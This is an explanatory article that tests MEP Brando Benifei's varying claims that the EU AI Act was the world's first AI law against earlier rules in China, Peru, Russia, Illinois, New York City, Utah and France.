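# Brando Benifei's claim that the EU AI Act is the world's first law of its kind

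## What did Benifei say, and what law was he describing?

"We finally have the world's first binding law on artificial intelligence," Brando Benifei told the European Parliament on 12 March 2024. He meant the AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets the European Union's rules for those who build, sell or use artificial intelligence. The Parliament voted on it the next day. The Parliament's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, quoted the sentence, and the trade press repeated it. Electronic Specifier used part of it as a headline, *World's first binding law on artificial intelligence*.

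Benifei had been calling the Act a first since at least June 2023, but his wording varied. He sometimes called it the first law, sometimes the first horizontal law (one that covers a technology across all sectors, whereas most laws deal with a single use or industry), and once the first regulation of any kind. These differences matter because an earlier rule in another country could disprove one of these claims but not another.

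Benifei is an Italian member of the European Parliament (MEP) from the Democratic Party, which belongs to the centre-left Socialists and Democrats group. According to the biography in his conference abstract, *The European AI Act* (2024), he is in his third term, and The Parliament Magazine named him best MEP of the previous term for his work on this law. Jahangir (2026) later interviewed him for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about who should be held responsible for the damage AI systems cause.

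Benifei was co-rapporteur for the AI Act. The Parliament gives each bill to a rapporteur, a member who drafts amendments, gathers a majority for them and then negotiates with the national governments on the Parliament's behalf. Two committees shared this bill, so Benifei was rapporteur for the Internal Market Committee and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, for the Civil Liberties Committee. Benifei therefore knew the text about as well as anyone could, but he was also promoting it.

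### His statements in order

On 13 June 2023 the Parliament debated its position for talks with the governments. Benifei, speaking Italian, asked members for a mandate to negotiate on the "prima legge al mondo in materia", the first law in the world on the subject. The verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), gives the phrase without a qualifier. In the same speech he warned companies that voluntary codes of conduct were welcome only if nobody treated them as a substitute for the binding rules to come. Before the vote the next day he promised "a clear message to the rest of the world", according to the record of that sitting, the European Parliament's *Forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2023).

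A few days later he was more exact. In an interview dated 17 June for euradio's *Plénière au Parlement*, he described the bill as "a horizontal legislation, first time in the world". He again called the law horizontal in December 2023, when negotiators for the Parliament and the governments reached a deal. In the European Parliament's release on the agreement, also headed *Artificial Intelligence Act*, he referred to it as "the world's first horizontal legislation on artificial intelligence".

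The two lead committees approved the deal on 13 February 2024. Baccini (2024), in *A new decisive step for the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, reported Benifei's comment that the Europeans were "the first in the world to adopt such a comprehensive piece of legislation". The words "such a comprehensive" leave room for somebody else to have adopted a less comprehensive law earlier.

In his plenary speech of 12 March, Benifei then called the Act the "first binding law", without mentioning scope. On the morning of the vote, 13 March, the S&D Group published *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality, thanks to S&Ds*, in which he announced that "we finally have the world's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence", after two years of intense work. This is his broadest claim, but it may not reflect a change of mind. The Italian version of the Parliament's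 release, *Il Parlamento europeo approva la legge sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), renders his speech of the day before with the same opening about two intense years, but follows it with "la prima legge vincolante al mondo", the first binding law in the world. The two quotes look like edited versions of the same sentence, and "first-ever regulation" also appears in the group's headline, so a press officer could easily have changed the wording.

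The wording differs again in the conference abstract of November 2024, for a workshop on language technology in Bolzano: the Act "represents the world's first comprehensive regulatory framework on artificial intelligence". The printed biography ends with a leftover line in Italian, apparently from his office to the organisers, regretting that he was too busy to supply an abstract, so someone else may have written the one that appeared under his name.

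Benifei (2025) did not repeat the claim in *La costruzione dell'AI Act*, an article in an Italian journal of law and the life sciences that traces the law from the Commission's 2020 white paper to the final compromise. He wrote of binding rules "a livello europeo" (at the European level) and contrasted the European approach with technological laissez-faire and authoritarian state control. It is easier to defend the claim that this approach is different than the claim that the law came first.

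Benifei's wording seems to depend more on the occasion than on the date. He used both an unqualified version of the claim and a qualified one within the same week of June 2023. The unqualified versions come from speeches in the plenary chamber and from his own group's publicity, while the qualified ones come from an interview, a committee vote and the release on the December deal.

### How others put it

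Most other leading figures on the EU side qualified the claim. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen welcomed "the first-ever comprehensive legal framework on Artificial Intelligence worldwide" in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the political agreement* (2023). After the March vote, internal market commissioner Thierry Breton hailed "the world's 1st comprehensive, binding rules for trusted AI" in a post quoted by Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024). In CSIS's *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, Tudorache agreed with an interviewer that the Act would be the first "horizontal" legislation on AI in the world. In the same Socialist release as Benifei's "first-ever regulation", his colleague Petar Vitanov spoke of the "first comprehensive regulation in this area".

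Qualifiers are easily dropped, though. In the autumn of 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act* page made two different claims about the law. The summary line called it "the first-ever legal framework on AI", and the sentence below called it "the first-ever comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide".

The governments used a vaguer phrase. The Council of the EU's May 2024 press release, *Artificial intelligence (AI) act*, called the law "the first of its kind in the world". JURIST's *EU officially approves world's first landmark AI legislation* (2024) quotes Belgium's deputy prime minister, Petra De Sutter, using nearly the same phrase and adding that the law was for "human-centric, innovative, and safe" AI. Such a claim is hard to disprove because whoever makes it also decides which laws count as the same kind.

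A few people were more careful from the start about calling the law the first. Deirdre Clune, who spoke for the centre-right group in the debate of June 2023, called the bill "among the first global attempts to regulate AI". She was enthusiastic about it and thought it could become the world's default approach. Kateřina Konečná, of the Left group, said these would be the world's first rules on AI if the Parliament adopted them. She added that the EU should care less about being first than about whether the rules protected people, and she thought the text did not protect them well enough.

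Newspapers and news agencies mostly shortened the claim, as in ANSA's headline *European Parliament approves world's first AI law* (2024). But Nover, in *How to govern the unknown*, qualified it with "major" and "comprehensive", calling the Parliament "the world's first major government to pass comprehensive regulations" for AI. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU leaders give final go-ahead for AI act* (2024) attributed the claim to the politicians, calling the Act "what they are describing as" the first legislation of its kind.

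### What the Act contains

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do and sets stricter duties for riskier uses. For example, an employer may not use cameras that read the emotions of staff. It may use software that ranks job applicants, but this software is classed as high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in the Act. The software's maker must document it and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. If the employer's marketing department makes an artificial video of a real person, it must label the video as artificial. Many of the company's other uses of AI carry few duties or none.

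The European Commission counts nine banned practices. They include social scoring, manipulation that causes harm, scraping faces from the internet or camera footage to fill a facial recognition database, and predicting whether an individual will commit a crime. Police may not identify people by their faces in public spaces in real time, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a missing person. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, added the ninth ban, on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Council gave final approval to the AI part of the package in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

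High-risk uses include hiring, exam scoring, credit decisions, critical infrastructure, border control and the courts. These systems must keep logs, work accurately and remain under human oversight, and people whose rights a decision affects can complain and ask for an explanation. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers must follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the material they trained on. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

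*Innovation, transparency, and risk* (Baccini, 2024) set out the law's three tiers of fines on the day of the vote. A company that uses a banned practice risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling for most other breaches is 15 million euros or 3%. Giving the authorities false information can cost 7.5 million euros or a smaller share of turnover. Small firms face lower ceilings.

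The Act is "horizontal" in the sense that it can apply in any sector, to companies and public bodies alike. It exempts systems used only for military and defence purposes, as well as research, as Business Wales' *Artificial intelligence (AI) act* notes. Benifei told euradio that the strong rules would touch "only a limited part of the AI ecosystem", so most AI in a given sector may not be subject to the Act's main duties.

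### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council of the EU, where the national governments sit, settled its position on 6 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT appeared. The Parliament took longer, so it could respond to ChatGPT, and its version included a chapter on similar systems. Benifei told the chamber that the text had previously left these systems out. The Parliament passed this version on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to a dossier from Italy's lower house, the Camera dei deputati. Talks with the governments began that evening and ended on 8 December, after a final session of about 36 hours.

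Ambassadors of the 27 governments approved the deal on 2 February 2024, and the two committees approved it on 13 February by 71 votes to 8. The full Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council adopted it on 21 May, and the law entered into force on 1 August.

On 12 March 2024, when Benifei said "we finally have" a binding law, the EU did not yet have one. Parliament voted the next day, and what it passed was formally its "position at first reading", which members instructed their president to forward to the Council (European Parliament, 2024). Benifei's own group mentioned this remaining step in a note to editors under his quote. ANSA called the rest a formality, which was fair, since the governments had already agreed to the text. But the Council did not adopt the Act until ten weeks after his speech, and it came into force about ten weeks after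 that. If another legislature finished an AI law in those months, whether the EU was first depends on which of its dates one counts.

### Four properties to compare

To test a claim like Benifei's against a rival, one has to say what would count as a rival. Four properties do most of the sorting:

- **Binding force.** People must obey the rule. Strategies, ethical guidelines and voluntary codes drop out.
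- **Being a statute.** A legislature passed it, as opposed to a ministry or an agency. The AI Act qualifies, since the Parliament and the Council passed it together.
- **Horizontal scope.** It covers AI across sectors.
- **Penalties.** The rule sets its own punishment for a breach. A rule can bind people and still have no fines of its own, if it relies on those in older laws.

In autumn 2024, BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, used similar criteria to compare AI rules around the world. It asked whether each country's rules were binding, whether they covered specific sectors or applied across sectors, and whether sanctions were possible. Whether a legislature made the rules is a separate question, because some countries govern AI largely through ministries. One of them is China, whose rules on algorithms and chatbots are the most obvious rivals to the Act.

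The AI Act has all four properties. Benifei never claimed all four at once.

| Benifei's words | Binding force | Statute | Horizontal scope | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prima legge al mondo in materia", June 2023 | implied | yes, read strictly | no | no |
| "first horizontal legislation", December 2023 | implied | yes | yes | no |
| "such a comprehensive piece of legislation", February 2024 | implied | yes | yes | no |
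| "first binding law", 12 March 2024 | yes | yes, read strictly | no | no |
| "first-ever regulation", 13 March 2024 | implied | no | no | no |
| "first comprehensive regulatory framework", November 2024 | implied | no | yes | no |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. "Law" can mean a statute or, more broadly, any rule with legal force, and Benifei quite possibly meant the broader sense in "first binding law". Statutes normally bind anyway, so "binding" makes most sense as a contrast with voluntary codes, a contrast he had already drawn in June 2023. If he meant the broader sense, a ministry's order would also be a rival to the AI Act.

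"Regulation", the word in the group's release, is a worse choice than the December wording. In EU law, a regulation is an act that applies directly in every member country. The AI Act is certainly the first of those on AI, but only trivially, since no one except the EU makes them. In ordinary English a regulation is any official rule, and most readers of the release would have taken it that way. In that sense, a single earlier binding rule about AI, from any public body and on any one use, is enough to refute the claim. The December wording is much harder to refute, because a rival would have to be a statute and cover AI across sectors.

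## Did China have binding AI rules first?

China had two sets of binding AI rules in force on 13 June 2023, when Benifei asked the Parliament for a mandate to negotiate the world's first law on AI. It added a third that August, almost seven months before he spoke of the "first binding law". All three came from ministries and agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The national legislature passed none of them, and much of the dispute over Benifei's claim is about how important that is.

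### Recommendation algorithms, March 2022

The oldest of these rules, the provisions on recommendation algorithms, have been in force since 1 March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration issued them together with the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) apply to online services in mainland China that use algorithms to rank, filter, personalise or generate what people see. They also cover systems such as those delivery platforms use to assign jobs to couriers. The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that produce recommendations, so it is hard to argue that the Chinese provisions regulate a different technology.

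A company that runs such a service must tell users that it uses an algorithm, explain roughly how the algorithm works, and let them switch off personalised recommendations. It may not build algorithms that lead people into addiction or overspending, or use their shopping habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. These duties would fit in an EU consumer law, unlike the requirements to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to give prominence to suitable content on front pages and in lists of trending searches.

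Providers must also register with the regulator if their service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means that it could sway opinion or bring people together to act. Within ten working days of launch, they must file their name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment. They must then display their filing number, and they must also carry out a security assessment.

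Where no higher law sets a punishment, the authorities start with a warning and an order to fix the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend its updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The upper figure is about 14,000 US dollars, which is trivial for a large platform, so suspension would hurt it more.

CSIS's translated Chinese commentary *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河* claims in its title that users can finally turn recommendations off and that China has set a world precedent. The text limits the precedent to "specific algorithms", a more careful claim than some of Benifei's.

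### Deepfakes and other generated media, January 2023

According to China Law & Practice's *Provisions for the Administration of Deep Synthesis* (2023), China's Cyberspace Administration and its ministries for industry and public security issued rules on "deep synthesis" on 25 November 2022, effective from 10 January 2023. Deep synthesis is the regulators' term for text, sound, images and video that software generates or alters. ChatGPT appeared a few days after the rules were issued, but they already covered systems like it. Their list of technologies includes "question-and-answer dialogues" along with face swapping, voice imitation and music generation, according to AGORA's unofficial translation, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022).

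The deep synthesis provisions bind the companies that offer these services, the firms that supply their technology, users, and app stores, which must check a service's security assessment and filing. Providers must verify each user's identity, for instance through a mobile number or identity card, before letting that person publish anything. They must also review what users enter and what the system produces, keep logs and report illegal material. If a tool edits faces or voices, its provider must prompt users to get separate consent from the people whose faces or voices they edit, and the tool needs a security assessment.

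All generated or edited content must carry a marking that does not interfere with use. Content that might mislead the public, such as a cloned voice or a face swap, also needs a conspicuous label. Nobody may remove or hide the marking or the label.

Article 22 directs the authorities to punish violations under existing laws and regulations, with heavier penalties where the consequences are serious. The provisions set no fines of their own.

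### Generative AI, August 2023

The Interim Measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Seven bodies, including the education and science ministries and the state planning agency, issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, called them China's first binding regulation on generative AI. They were the first rules written specifically for generative AI, but the deep synthesis provisions already bound companies whose systems generated text or images.

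AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover training data in much more detail than the earlier rules. Developers must use data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and get consent to use personal information unless another legal ground applies. They must also take steps to make the data more accurate and diverse. If people label the data by hand, the developer must give them clear written instructions, train them and spot-check their work.

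The provider is responsible, as the producer, for whatever its system generates. The content rules require adherence to the "Core Socialist Values" and ban material that incites subversion or separatism. The same article requires providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age or health, which is also an aim of the AI Act. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have other authorities take technical measures against it, which can mean blocking it.

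Penalties under the Interim Measures again come from higher laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and eventually suspend the service. In 2023 the Cybersecurity Law's maximum fines for neglecting security duties were far below the AI Act's top fines. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) puts the Chinese limits at 100,000 yuan for ordinary network operators and 1 million yuan (about 143,000 dollars) for operators of critical infrastructure.

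| Chinese rules | In force from | On 13 June 2023 | Statute | Horizontal scope | Penalties of their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation provisions | 1 March 2022 | in force | no | no | fines up to 100,000 yuan, suspension |
| Deep synthesis provisions | 10 January 2023 | in force | no | no | no fines; other laws apply |
| Interim Measures | 15 August 2023 | published draft | no | no | warnings, suspension |

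By the time of the December 2023 deal, when Benifei spoke of the "first horizontal legislation", all three were in force.

### What the Parliament said about China

Speakers in the European Parliament's debate of 13 June 2023 mentioned China often, nearly always as a surveillance state. Tudorache listed mass surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing, and told members, "That's what China does, not us." Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, associated face recognition in public places with China. Kim Van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted Europe to find its own path between Chinese surveillance and American tech capitalism. Patrick Breyer warned of a high-tech surveillance state on the Chinese model, and Sergey Lagodinsky reminded colleagues that they were not the Chinese People's Congress.

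Even Andreas Schwab, who defended exceptions for finding missing children and fighting terrorism, said that Europe did not want to become like China. His Spanish colleague Javier Zarzalejos complained that people used comparisons with China to silence anyone who raised a legitimate security concern.

Nobody in the European Parliament's record, including the written statements, mentioned that China already regulated AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, came closest when she said that Europe should not let the Chinese communist state set the rules of the game for technology. But she was arguing that police should be able to use AI in real time to stop terrorists and kidnappers.

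Several speakers made claims that are hard to reconcile with the Chinese rules. Laurence Farreng, a French liberal, called the EU the first institution and the first continent to set rules for AI. In a written statement, the Polish conservative Karol Karski claimed that no law had so far governed how people create, sell and deploy it. Near the end, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, told members that many of them had noted that Europe was "the first to move on legislation, on binding obligation, on enforcement", a claim that was wrong at least about binding obligation.

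In his speech, Benifei called for watermarks to make the output of generative AI identifiable, and said the coming negotiations should spell out the requirement more clearly. China had already been requiring providers to mark such output since January.

Some members may not have known about the Chinese rules. Others may have seen them as censorship rather than AI regulation. The rules' content duties give some support to that view, but rules that serve censorship can still bind AI companies.

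### A chatbot in August 2023

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect. The company was subject to all three sets of Chinese rules at once.

Baidu first needed lawful training data, with consent or another legal ground for any personal information in it. It then had to submit a security assessment and an algorithm filing to the regulator if Ernie Bot had the power to sway public opinion, which Baidu could hardly deny for a chatbot open to anyone in the country. The filing procedure and its ten-day deadline came from the 2022 recommendation provisions, to which the Interim Measures refer. Under the written rules, a company could therefore file after launch, although the security assessment was a separate duty.

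Once the bot was running, the deep synthesis provisions required identity checks and labels. The Interim Measures required Baidu to make an agreement with each registered user, protect what users typed in, and take steps to keep children from becoming dependent on the service. If the bot produced something illegal, Baidu had to stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors could ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm worked.

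If Baidu had offered the same bot to Europeans that day, it would have had no obligations under the AI Act, because negotiators were still months from a deal. Thierry Breton had told the June debate that the law would not take effect until 2026, and had promoted a voluntary "AI Pact" to prepare companies in the meantime. Baidu would still have had to follow the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as any company handling Europeans' personal data must. But the GDPR is not an AI law, and China had data protection legislation too.

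For a public chatbot, then, China's binding rules came first by a clear margin.

### The defence of Benifei's claim

One defence of Benifei's claim is that the Chinese rules rank below laws. Laws passed by the National People's Congress or its standing committee rank highest in ordinary Chinese legislation, followed by the administrative regulations of the State Council (the central government) and then by departmental rules. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in a Chinese state news magazine, classes the Interim Measures as departmental rules. Article 2 of the recommendation provisions reflects their lower rank by giving precedence to any law or administrative regulation that contains a different rule.

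This defence works if "law" means a statute. It does little to justify the word "binding", since a company that ignored the Cyberspace Administration could be forced to stop offering its service. It also doesn't justify his group's phrase "first-ever regulation".

Scope is a better argument for Benifei's claim. The Chinese instruments concern internet information services and generative AI offered to the public, so they would normally not cover software that an employer runs on its own computers to rank job applicants, or much of the AI in factories and hospitals. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the Chinese approach vertical, meaning that regulators write separate rules for particular uses of AI.

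China had also regulated companies' algorithms without placing comparable limits on the state's own cameras. AGORA classifies the deep synthesis provisions as applying mainly to the private sector, whereas the AI Act restricts what police and other authorities may do. The members who kept talking about Chinese surveillance had a point, though they never put it in these terms.

Defenders of Benifei's claim can also cite the Interim Measures' exemption for organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank could give its staff an internal chatbot without having to follow these rules. The AI Act also has exemptions, but China's is wider because it covers ordinary business use.

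The legal scholar Angela Zhang takes a more generous view of the Chinese rules and counts them among the earliest and most comprehensive on AI. Whether the AI Act is still the "first comprehensive regulatory framework" depends on whether "comprehensive" refers to depth or breadth. The Chinese rules regulate public chatbots in depth, with identity checks, content review and responsibility for the output, and some of these duties have no counterpart in the AI Act. The AI Act is much broader than the three national instruments, so "first horizontal legislation" is still accurate.

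### Shenzhen and Shanghai

China's local laws are stronger evidence against Benifei's claim. Shenzhen and Shanghai both adopted legislation on the AI industry in 2022, more than a year before the EU's December 2023 deal. Both are local regulations, passed by city legislatures rather than a ministry. They cover AI in general and, according to Liaowang, classify it by risk, as the AI Act does. The cities use advance assessment and risk warnings for high-risk applications, and advance disclosure and later controls for medium- and low-risk ones.

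On a literal reading, Shenzhen's law might be the first horizontal legislation on AI. The main objection is that both cities were mostly trying to help the industry. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Liaowang that the aim in 2022, before large models had reached the public, was to help the industry get established. Shenzhen's law, for instance, requires the city government to publish lists of places where it wants AI used, whereas the EU AI Act bans social scoring. The two laws also apply only within their cities, so Benifei could fairly reply that he was comparing countries. But he did not say so, and "first in the world" does not obviously exclude a law from a city as large as Shenzhen.

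More local laws are in draft. Hangzhou and Guangdong province published drafts for comment between July and September 2026, and legislatures in Jiangsu province and several other cities were already reviewing theirs. Some of the drafts are stricter than the 2022 laws. Jiangsu's would entitle people to an explanation of algorithmic decisions that may affect them in areas such as health care, finance or the courts. Hangzhou's would require the authorities to guard against employers using AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs.

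### Has China passed a national AI law since?

Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November 2026 that China still had no unified national law on AI. The day before, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, had promised faster work on "foundational" and comprehensive AI legislation, but gave no date in the remarks Caixin reported. In the spring, the justice minister, He Rong, had also promised to speed up research on an AI law.

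China has since added AI to a national statute. In October 2025 the standing committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding the law's first article specifically on AI, according to Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025). The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 reads more like industrial policy than like the AI Act. The Library of Congress summarises it as promising state support for AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and encouraging the use of AI in cybersecurity.

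The amendment's stronger provisions raise the top fine to 2 million yuan for ordinary network operators and 10 million for operators of critical infrastructure. The Interim Measures rely on penalties in the Cybersecurity Law and other laws, so an AI company whose breach also falls under the Cybersecurity Law may now face a larger fine than it did in 2023. The amendment doesn't support China's claim to have been first, because it came more than a year after the AI Act entered into force.

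Lawmakers are also working on a statute for one use of AI, self-driving cars. Zhang (2026), in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告*, reported that the standing committee received a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law on 25 August 2026 that includes a system of safety rules for these cars. The revision would be a binding statute, but it would not be horizontal.

The standing committee met again and voted on 6 November, three days after Wang's promise. According to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), it adopted laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and activities in Antarctica. The AI item was a treaty that lawmakers ratified to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

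## Did any other place pass an AI law earlier?

China still has no national statute on AI, but Peru has had one since July 2023. The leaders of Peru's Congress signed Law 31814 on 13 June 2023, the same day Benifei asked the European Parliament for a mandate to negotiate the world's first law on the subject. President Dina Boluarte promulgated it on 4 July, and the official gazette published it the next day. Laws in Peru normally take effect the day after publication, so this one was in force five months before EU negotiators reached their deal.

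### Peru's law of principles

Congreso de la República's *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023) consists of six principles, five short articles and a final provision. It covers all sectors, since Article 2 declares that promoting AI in health, justice, defence and every other economic and social activity is in the national interest. The law defines AI as an emerging general-purpose technology with the potential to improve people's wellbeing, which is too vague to help a judge decide whether a given program is AI. Its definition of "AI-based systems" is more usable.

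The law contains very little about what companies must do, and it sets no penalties. One principle is that AI must not violate people's privacy, but this is worded as a duty on AI, not on anyone who makes or uses it. The definite duties fall on the government. A digital secretariat in the prime minister's office has to supervise AI and send Congress a yearly report, and the executive had 90 working days to issue a detailed regulation.

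The executive missed that deadline by almost two years. The prime minister's office, the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros (2025), published the regulation as *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* on 9 September 2025. It entered into force on 22 January 2026, according to Osterling's *Entra en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). Unlike the law, the regulation imposes real duties. It bans some uses, such as predicting from a personality profile that someone will commit a crime, and classes others, including hiring and credit scoring, as high-risk. Companies that develop or deploy high-risk systems must record their data sources and explain to users what the systems do.

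Even so, the regulation is less strict than the AI Act. Public bodies must assess the impact of a high-risk system in advance, but for private companies this is voluntary. The secretariat can't fine anyone and has to refer breaches to other authorities. Most duties for private companies take effect in stages. Larger companies had until September 2026 to comply in health and finance, and have until September 2027 for uses in employment.

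Peru's law is the best counterexample to Benifei's December 2023 phrase, "first horizontal legislation". It was national, a legislature had passed it, and it covered AI in every sector. Benifei probably meant legislation that companies have to obey, but he did not say "binding" in December, and when he used that word in March 2024 he left out "horizontal". Peru's law would be a much weaker objection to a claim that included both words.

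CELE, a research centre on freedom of expression in Argentina, credits Peru with Latin America's first specific legal framework for AI and describes the EU's as the most comprehensive so far.

### Russia's experiment in Moscow

Russia passed a national statute on AI three years before Peru, but it applied only to Moscow. Federal Law 123-FZ of 24 April 2020 created a special legal regime there for five years from 1 July 2020. According to Lidings' *Starting from 1 July 2020 an experiment will be conducted in Moscow*, the main purpose was to find out how AI technologies work and which parts of the economy need them before the authorities decided whether to change other laws.

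According to Clifford Chance's *Moscow Acts as Test-bed for Russian AI Regulation* (2020), the law covered computer vision, speech recognition, automated decision-making and other AI methods, but applied only to Moscow-registered businesses on a special city register. Its definition of AI required results at least comparable to those of human intellectual work, so on a literal reading it excluded programs that performed worse than that.

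Companies on the register gained more than they gave up. They could process anonymised personal data, including health data, without people's prior approval. In return, they had to sign an agreement with the city, not share the data with companies outside the scheme, and destroy it if they left. These duties bound only the companies that joined. DataGuidance describes Russian AI regulation of this kind as mainly an incentive for businesses to develop the technology.

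The Moscow law contradicts Benifei's unqualified "first law in the world on the subject", since it was a statute on AI that had been in force for almost three years when he spoke. It is weaker evidence against "first horizontal legislation", because it covered many sectors but only in one city. Russia did not get a law on large AI models until July 2026, as Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported.

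### Job applicants in Illinois and New York City

American legislators started with narrower problems, and their laws applied to ordinary companies much earlier. Illinois adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* in August 2019, and it took effect on 1 January 2020. An employer that wants AI to analyse applicants' recorded interviews must first tell them so, explain how the AI works and what kinds of characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. If an applicant asks for the video to be deleted, the employer must delete it within 30 days, and so must anyone else who received a copy.

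The Illinois act contains no penalties, but it is a statute with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name, and employers had been legally required to obey it for more than four years when Benifei spoke of the "world's first binding law on artificial intelligence". Taken literally, his claim was wrong. Illinois is only a state and its act covers a single step in hiring, but the phrase "first binding law" doesn't exclude state laws or narrow ones.

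New York City went further with Local Law 144, which its council passed on 10 November 2021 and which became law without the mayor's signature on 11 December, according to AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*. The law, New York City Council's *A Local Law to amend the administrative code* (2021), covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to score or classify people for hiring or promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. They must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

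The auditor has to compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. But the law doesn't set a minimum ratio. The agency that enforces it told employers in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) that the law requires no specific action in response to the results, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The agency also said that the company that made the tool isn't responsible for the audit. The AI Act, by contrast, puts most of the duties for hiring software on the software's maker.

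Fines in New York are up to 500 dollars for a first violation and between 500 and 1,500 dollars for each later one. Each day of using a tool without an audit is a separate violation, so an employer that did this for 30 days could owe up to 44,000 dollars, plus any fines for missing notices. That might worry a small firm, but it is far less than the fines in the AI Act.

The law took effect on 1 January 2023, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", citing badly handled complaints and inaccurate compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Poor enforcement is a good reason to doubt how much the law achieved, but the law is still binding.

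### Utah signs on the day of the vote

Among the other candidates for the first AI law, Utah's is the closest in date to the EU's. According to the bill history in the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), the state Senate passed it 26 to 0 and the House 73 to 0, both in February 2024. It reached the governor on 12 March, the day Benifei told the Parliament "we finally have" a binding law. Governor Spencer Cox signed it on 13 March, the day the Parliament voted.

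The signature completed Utah's law, whereas the European text still needed the Council's approval. Greenberg Traurig's *Utah Enacts First AI-Focused Consumer Protection Legislation in US* gave the law's starting date as 1 May 2024. That was 20 days before the Council adopted the AI Act and three months before the Act entered into force, so Utah was first unless the AI Act is dated from the Parliament's vote.

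The duties are modest, though. The enrolled text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) requires a business whose chatbot deals with consumers to disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a consumer asks. People in licensed occupations must disclose this without being asked, before a written exchange or at the start of a spoken one. A company can't escape consumer protection law by arguing that the AI made the misleading statement. Fines go up to $2,500 per violation. The act also created a state AI office and a "learning laboratory" where companies can test AI under temporarily relaxed rules.

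National Law Review's *Understanding the Utah AI Act and Newly Effective Amendments* (2025) called Utah's law "comprehensive artificial intelligence legislation". If a law counts as comprehensive because it requires chatbots to be disclosed, then being comprehensive can't support the AI Act's claim to be the world's first. Under a stricter definition, Utah's law doesn't challenge that claim, because it has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems and sets no safety duties for the developers of powerful models.

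### Automated decisions in Europe since 1978

France regulated some of what AI now does decades before anyone proposed the AI Act. Its data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from basing decisions that involve judging a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Public authorities and private companies could use a profile for such decisions, but not as the only basis. The law also gave people the right to know and challenge the reasoning behind automated processing when the results were used against them.

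The EU later adopted a similar rule for all its members, now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A bank's automatic refusal of a loan is the standard example. The rule has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises, but in the first two cases the person can still demand that a human look at the decision.

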